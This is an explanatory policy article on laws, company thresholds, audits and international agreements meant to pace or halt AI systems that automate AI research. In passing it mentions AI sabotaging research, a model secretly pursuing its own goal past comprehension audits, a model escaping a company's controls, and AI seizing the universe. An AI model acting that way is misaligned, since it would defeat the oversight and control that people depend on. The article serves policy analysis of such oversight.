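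A judge could read "automate" as doing all of the research without people, which nobody has shown a model can do. "Greatly accelerate" would still be open to argument. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which might or might not qualify. Such vagueness is a serious flaw in a law with sentences of up to 20 years, especially since, as Schlangen points out, the law would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

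The sponsors could answer that they want to stop the frontier companies' current work, and that the bill would pause it anyway. But the list of banned traits would cause trouble again when the pause ended. Even if the new department wrote good rules, nearly every frontier model might still be banned for having one of those traits, unless the department could grant exceptions.

In November Casar said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the new Congress. Its drafters could choose a narrower test, such as a measured rate of progress, or training a successor that no person has approved. Companies would then know what the law forbids, but they could also avoid it more easily. One researcher Field and colleagues interviewed thought the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about.

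Both bills would also make companies wait for an agency that doesn't exist yet. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rule in January 2013. If a Department of Artificial Intelligence worked at the same speed, the pause would last about two and a half years.

If companies had to pause until the department finished its rules, slow rulemaking would delay their work without delaying protection, so they would have good reason to give the department the information it needed. But a president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, and one who wanted faster progress could rush through weak rules.

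### Reporting and the EU's rules

A reporting duty doesn't need as exact a definition as a ban, because a company that reports unnecessarily loses only some staff time. The words "automate or greatly accelerate" would work much better in a rule about when to notify the government than in the definition of a crime.

The trigger in the AI Incident Reporting Act is similar, but it applies only if an internal model shows the ability unprompted. That condition could exclude most of the relevant cases, because employees usually ask models to do research. A company whose staff had told its models to run every experiment might have nothing to report.

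The trigger also describes an event, while acceleration may be gradual. Suppose each new model makes research 10% faster than the one before. No single model might look important, but after seven of them research would be almost twice as fast, since

$$1.1^7 \approx 1.95$$

A regularly reported figure, such as how much faster research is going than a year earlier, would show this. The government would still need another law to act on it.

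The EU's AI Act only partly covers automated AI research. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as a possible source of loss of control. Developers who sign the code must consider whether a model can automate AI research. These duties apply both during development and after release, so they can cover internal use of a model that will later go on sale.

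A model that never goes on sale is probably outside the Act. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. An explanatory passage also excludes a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others. Lawyers could argue about whether a model that builds a commercial model is essential to that product. Even if the Commission won that argument, its strongest power would be to take the model off the European market, which wouldn't affect a model that only does research in a Californian data center.

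### Pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down later, a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. According to IFP, the letter depends on the claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that the option to pace it is a good response. IFP found some empirical support for the first claim but considered the other two harder to measure and more dependent on qualitative arguments.

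OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development. That could mean anything from a short delay to a global treaty, so they may be supporting different things.

Under IFP's more specific proposal, the government would first decide which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move people and computing power from that research to other work, which could include making AI safer, making society more resilient, serving customers, and developing new uses for existing AI. IFP hopes that thresholds would help people on opposing sides agree, because many of them disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Someone who expects no acceleration gives up little by accepting a limit that applies only if progress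 accelerates.

IFP does not specify the thresholds. As a hypothetical example, a company might have to act once its models are improving at more than twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, the period METR used for comparison. An outside evaluator would measure the pace every quarter.

The first difficulty is that the measurements are uncertain. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9-fold, within a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic is just below the threshold if the rule uses the central estimate, already past it if the rule uses the upper end, and may be far below it if the rule uses the lower end. An if-then commitment has to specify in advance which figure counts, or people will argue about it when the result comes in. It seems reasonable to act on the upper end if the measure is mild, such as more frequent reports, and to demand stronger evidence before cutting a company's research.

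Now suppose a company is clearly over the threshold at 2.5 times the old pace. It uses 50,000 chips for automated research, and the rule makes it move half of them to safety work and customers. If the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power, the new pace is

$$2.5 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.8$$

The company is below the threshold again, but its models are still improving almost twice as fast as before. To return to the old pace, it would have to move 84% of the chips. This fits IFP's expectation that paced research could still be much faster than today's. But the result depends on the invented exponent. If the exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.5, meaning that computing power matters less, halving the chips would leave the pace at about 2.03, still over the threshold.

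Companies could also relabel their work, as Westover and Sheffield warned. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could call the same experiment safety research before an inspection and product development afterwards. Measurement also takes time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and at METR's latest rate, the time horizon would have grown by about 60% in that period.

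### California's pacing bill

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, to regulate the pace of AI development. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check these figures. The state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power used for frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research.

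KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that legislators said their package included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. More detailed accounts describe limits and delays, which would amount to a moratorium only if the state made them very strict. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would review the limits every quarter and that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies.

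Computing power is a better measure for limiting a company's research than for setting a training-compute threshold, because differences in how many operations each model needs would matter little. But more efficient algorithms would let companies do more research within the same limit, which is one reason to review the limit often.

The delay on internal use may be the more powerful tool. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, growth was limited to about fivefold a year with a new generation of models every three months. If the company had to wait another three months before using each generation for research, the limit would fall to 2.25-fold, the same as with a new generation every six months.

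An inspector can use dated records to check whether a company observed a waiting period, without judging which experiments count as safety research. But the law would have to define when a model becomes "new". Developers save many versions of a model during training, and a company might claim that its latest version was only a small update to one that had already completed the waiting period.

The Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it would need experts it doesn't have now. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, supported the bill because companies under competitive pressure were unwilling to risk falling behind. One state can reduce that pressure only for companies its law covers. A developer might move its research elsewhere and challenge the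 law in court, and Congress could override it, as the FRONTIER Act would for three years.

A companion bill, AB 1, deals with individual models. According to Newsweek, it would require developers to assess severe threats such as recursive self-improvement before they use a model internally or release it. The state would assign the evaluators, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. This would close much of the gap left by rules that apply only once a model is released.

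### The companies' own thresholds

Three leading developers wrote if-then commitments on automated AI research before legislators took up the idea. The thresholds are in the 2025 versions of their safety frameworks.

| Company | Earlier threshold | Higher threshold | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automated AI research, for example a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Tighter security, then a halt to development until adequate safeguards are specified |
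| Anthropic | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | AI dramatically speeds up the growth in model capability | Tighter security, and a written case that the company has reduced the risk from misaligned models |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Tighter security, and safety reviews that can cover large-scale internal use |

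The same evidence could meet one company's threshold but not another's. A company whose models improved at twice the old pace would be far below OpenAI's fivefold example, but it might already have crossed Google's earlier threshold, depending on what "substantially" means. A law that only required companies to follow their own frameworks would therefore apply different rules to similar work.

Better security stops a rival or a hostile government from stealing the model, but it does little to control what the model does for its owner. Only OpenAI's higher threshold clearly requires a halt. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This makes sense for a company that doesn't want to lose to a less careful rival, but OpenAI might then drop the halt when competition is most intense.

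AI companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed a line set in their own policies, and they can change that line. Anthropic has revised its policy. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but doesn't require the framework to stay demanding.

### Comprehension audits

A company could satisfy most of these rules while its staff no longer understood what their AI systems had built. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing for this directly, in what they call comprehension audits. An audit would work like this:

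1. Independent auditors, preferably working inside the company, follow its research and choose a "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. One contribution may include the work of hundreds of AI agents.
2. The auditors study the contribution and invite the people who directed it and accepted the result.
3. Those people explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. Between them they must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done. They need good familiarity with the findings and the analysis.
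4. The auditors grade the answers, and the team can appeal.
5. If the team fails, it stops developing that contribution, and the company holds back any release that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the team's whole unit loses permission to release models and has to withdraw the affected releases.

Suppose an AI suggests removing a tenth of the training data, and the next model writes better code. The auditors might ask what kind of data the team removed, how the team knew the removal caused the improvement, and what else changed. If nobody can explain the change, the company can't build on it yet.

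Under this method, a team that has paused can resume once it can explain its work, which is an unusually clear condition. The method doesn't require a forecast or a measure of how fast AI is improving.

Bodkin and colleagues give some evidence that understanding is declining. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has increased while people write fewer review comments per line, though this may also be because the code is simpler or AI has already checked it. They also cite randomized experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and, on average, didn't save much time. This evidence doesn't show that audits would make a dangerous model less likely.

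Sampling keeps the cost down and leaves gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff don't understand 5% of a company's contributions, and that auditors check 30 of the 1,000 it makes each quarter. The chance that they find at least one of the poorly understood ones is about

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

However, each contribution has only a 3% chance of being audited. The audits would probably expose a bad habit within a few months but would usually miss a single dangerous change. Auditors would be more likely to catch one if they could identify the most important contributions and audit those.

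The audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose has a more basic limit. It doesn't require researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can do so reliably. A team could know exactly how it had trained a model, pass the audit, and still not know that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. The auditors would also need to understand the research well enough to recognize a confident but wrong answer, so they would come from the small group of experts that governments already struggle to hire.

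### Conditions for starting again

The proposals differ most in how clearly they answer the question of when a company could resume.

| Proposal | Work it covers | How outsiders would know | What stops the work | What restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act | Models that recursively self-improve | Auditors inside each company | A ban and licensing | Federal safeguards and the agency's approval |
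| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI, and any system with a precursor trait | Plans that companies must submit | A pause, a ban and criminal penalties | New rules end the pause, but not clearly the ban on traits |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Internal models that can speed up AI research | Company reports | Nothing in the reporting duty | No stop to lift |
| IFP's pacing | Research above a preset threshold | Company data and new verification tools | Incentives to move people and chips | Progress on safety, still to be defined |
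| California's SB 27 | Frontier research and the internal models that automate it | Monthly reports with outside checks | Limits on computing power and internal use | The state relaxes the limits |
| Comprehension audits | Any significant research contribution | Independent auditors | A failed audit | The team shows that it understands the work |

Even people who share the same worries may not agree on what "safe enough" means. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list specific, achievable conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One member dropped out because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions. Some wanted better cybersecurity first, while others wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with human interests. Another condition, which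 Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was a guarantee that AI wouldn't use space probes to seize most of the universe.

He thinks they disagreed because they were imagining different futures. If self-improvement produces a much better version of today's AI, which still acts mainly through computers, then fixing software flaws is a sensible precaution. Those fixes would help little against an AI that ran its own robot factories, and perhaps not at all against one that thought in ways people couldn't follow. The group was small and already skeptical, so its disagreement doesn't prove that agreement is impossible. But if an agency had to approve self-improvement "when it is safe", its experts would disagree in the same way, and a court would review whatever the agency decided.

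A legislature could approve AI self-improvement one step at a time, so that each decision would depend on fewer predictions about the distant future. For example, it could allow a company's AI to run experiments after the company had shown that its monitoring caught sabotage planted as a test, but require a new decision before AI could choose the next model's goals.

### Why one country may not hold back alone

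American rules would leave companies in other countries free to continue. Roll Call reports that Casar has heard this objection from people in the industry, some of whom oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

Conitzer uses a simple game to examine when such reasoning holds. Two countries, or two companies, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives whoever does it a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage *r* to both, because a disaster wouldn't stay within one country.

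If the two countries' risks add together, a country that starts changes its own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does, so it starts whenever *r* is below 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, which is a loss when *r* is above one-half. When *r* is between one-half and 1, both countries therefore start even though both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. One country's restraint is least stable in this case, because the country that holds back suffers the damage the other causes and gains nothing.

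The result changes if self-improving AI is either always disastrous or always safe, whoever builds it, and nobody knows which. A second project then adds no risk, so once one country has started, the other gains 1 by joining, however large *r* is.

| Damage *r* from one project | If the risks add up | If a second project adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
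| 0.75 | Both start and lose | Both start and gain |
| 1.5 | Neither starts | Both start, or neither does |

In the bottom right case, two outcomes are stable. Each country would rather hold back as long as the other does, but if each expects the other to start, both will start and lose. Conitzer compares this to two neighbors who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too.

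He suspects the truth lies between the two extremes. Suppose a second project adds half as much damage as the first. Then a country whose rival has started a project gains by joining unless *r* is above 2, while a country whose rival holds back should also hold back if *r* is above 1. If *r* is between 1 and 2, the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by secretly breaking its promise, so a treaty needs inspections and a penalty. In the flammable house, though, neither side wants to start first, so reliable information that the other is holding back could be enough to keep both from starting.

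The game assumes both sides see the same risk. But one government may think *r* is 1.5 while the other thinks it is 0.25, and the second will start regardless of what the first does. Research that narrowed this disagreement could be as useful as a better inspection system. Conitzer thinks people don't yet understand the risks well enough to call self-improvement safe.

### What verification would need

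An inspector who wanted to check a limit on automated AI research would need to know how many advanced chips a country has, where they are, and what they are used for. The inspector could find out the first two for large sites, because data centers use a lot of electricity and are visible from space, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check each other's missile numbers without entering each other's territory.

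It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. Suppose a country has a million chips and is allowed to use 200,000 of them for AI research. If it secretly moves a quarter of the other 800,000 to research, it doubles the number of chips it uses for research, but the buildings look the same in satellite images.

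The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later rerun part of the declared training and check whether they got the same numbers. This method suits one large training run better than automated research, which may consist of thousands of small experiments. A country would also worry that inspectors might steal its models.

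IFP wants CAISI and the industry to develop such technology together. It recommends shared hardware for testing, prize competitions and at least one data center whose work outsiders can fully verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor computing power in foreign countries without those countries' help. These projects would be worth starting early because governments can't negotiate inspections that nobody knows how to carry out. They would also be useful at home, since a regulator enforcing California's SB 27 would have to distinguish research from customer service too.

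### What the international calls commit anyone to

Scientists have found it easier than governments to agree on rules. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, declared that no AI should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The declaration does not bind any company or state. Bodkin and colleagues argue that human approval means little if the people giving it don't understand the work.

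Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives urged the United Nations in September 2026 to act. Trump opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI in his speech there.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be useful, because a developer that learns how another company's model escaped can check its own controls for the same weakness.

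Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). He can't require them to do it, and even if they met his deadline of November 2027, governments would still have to put the framework into their own laws.

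An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, and it could start with limited steps. IFP suggests that the two governments use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways to check each other's compliance. Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Neither proposal requires the two countries to agree first on whether to ban superintelligence.
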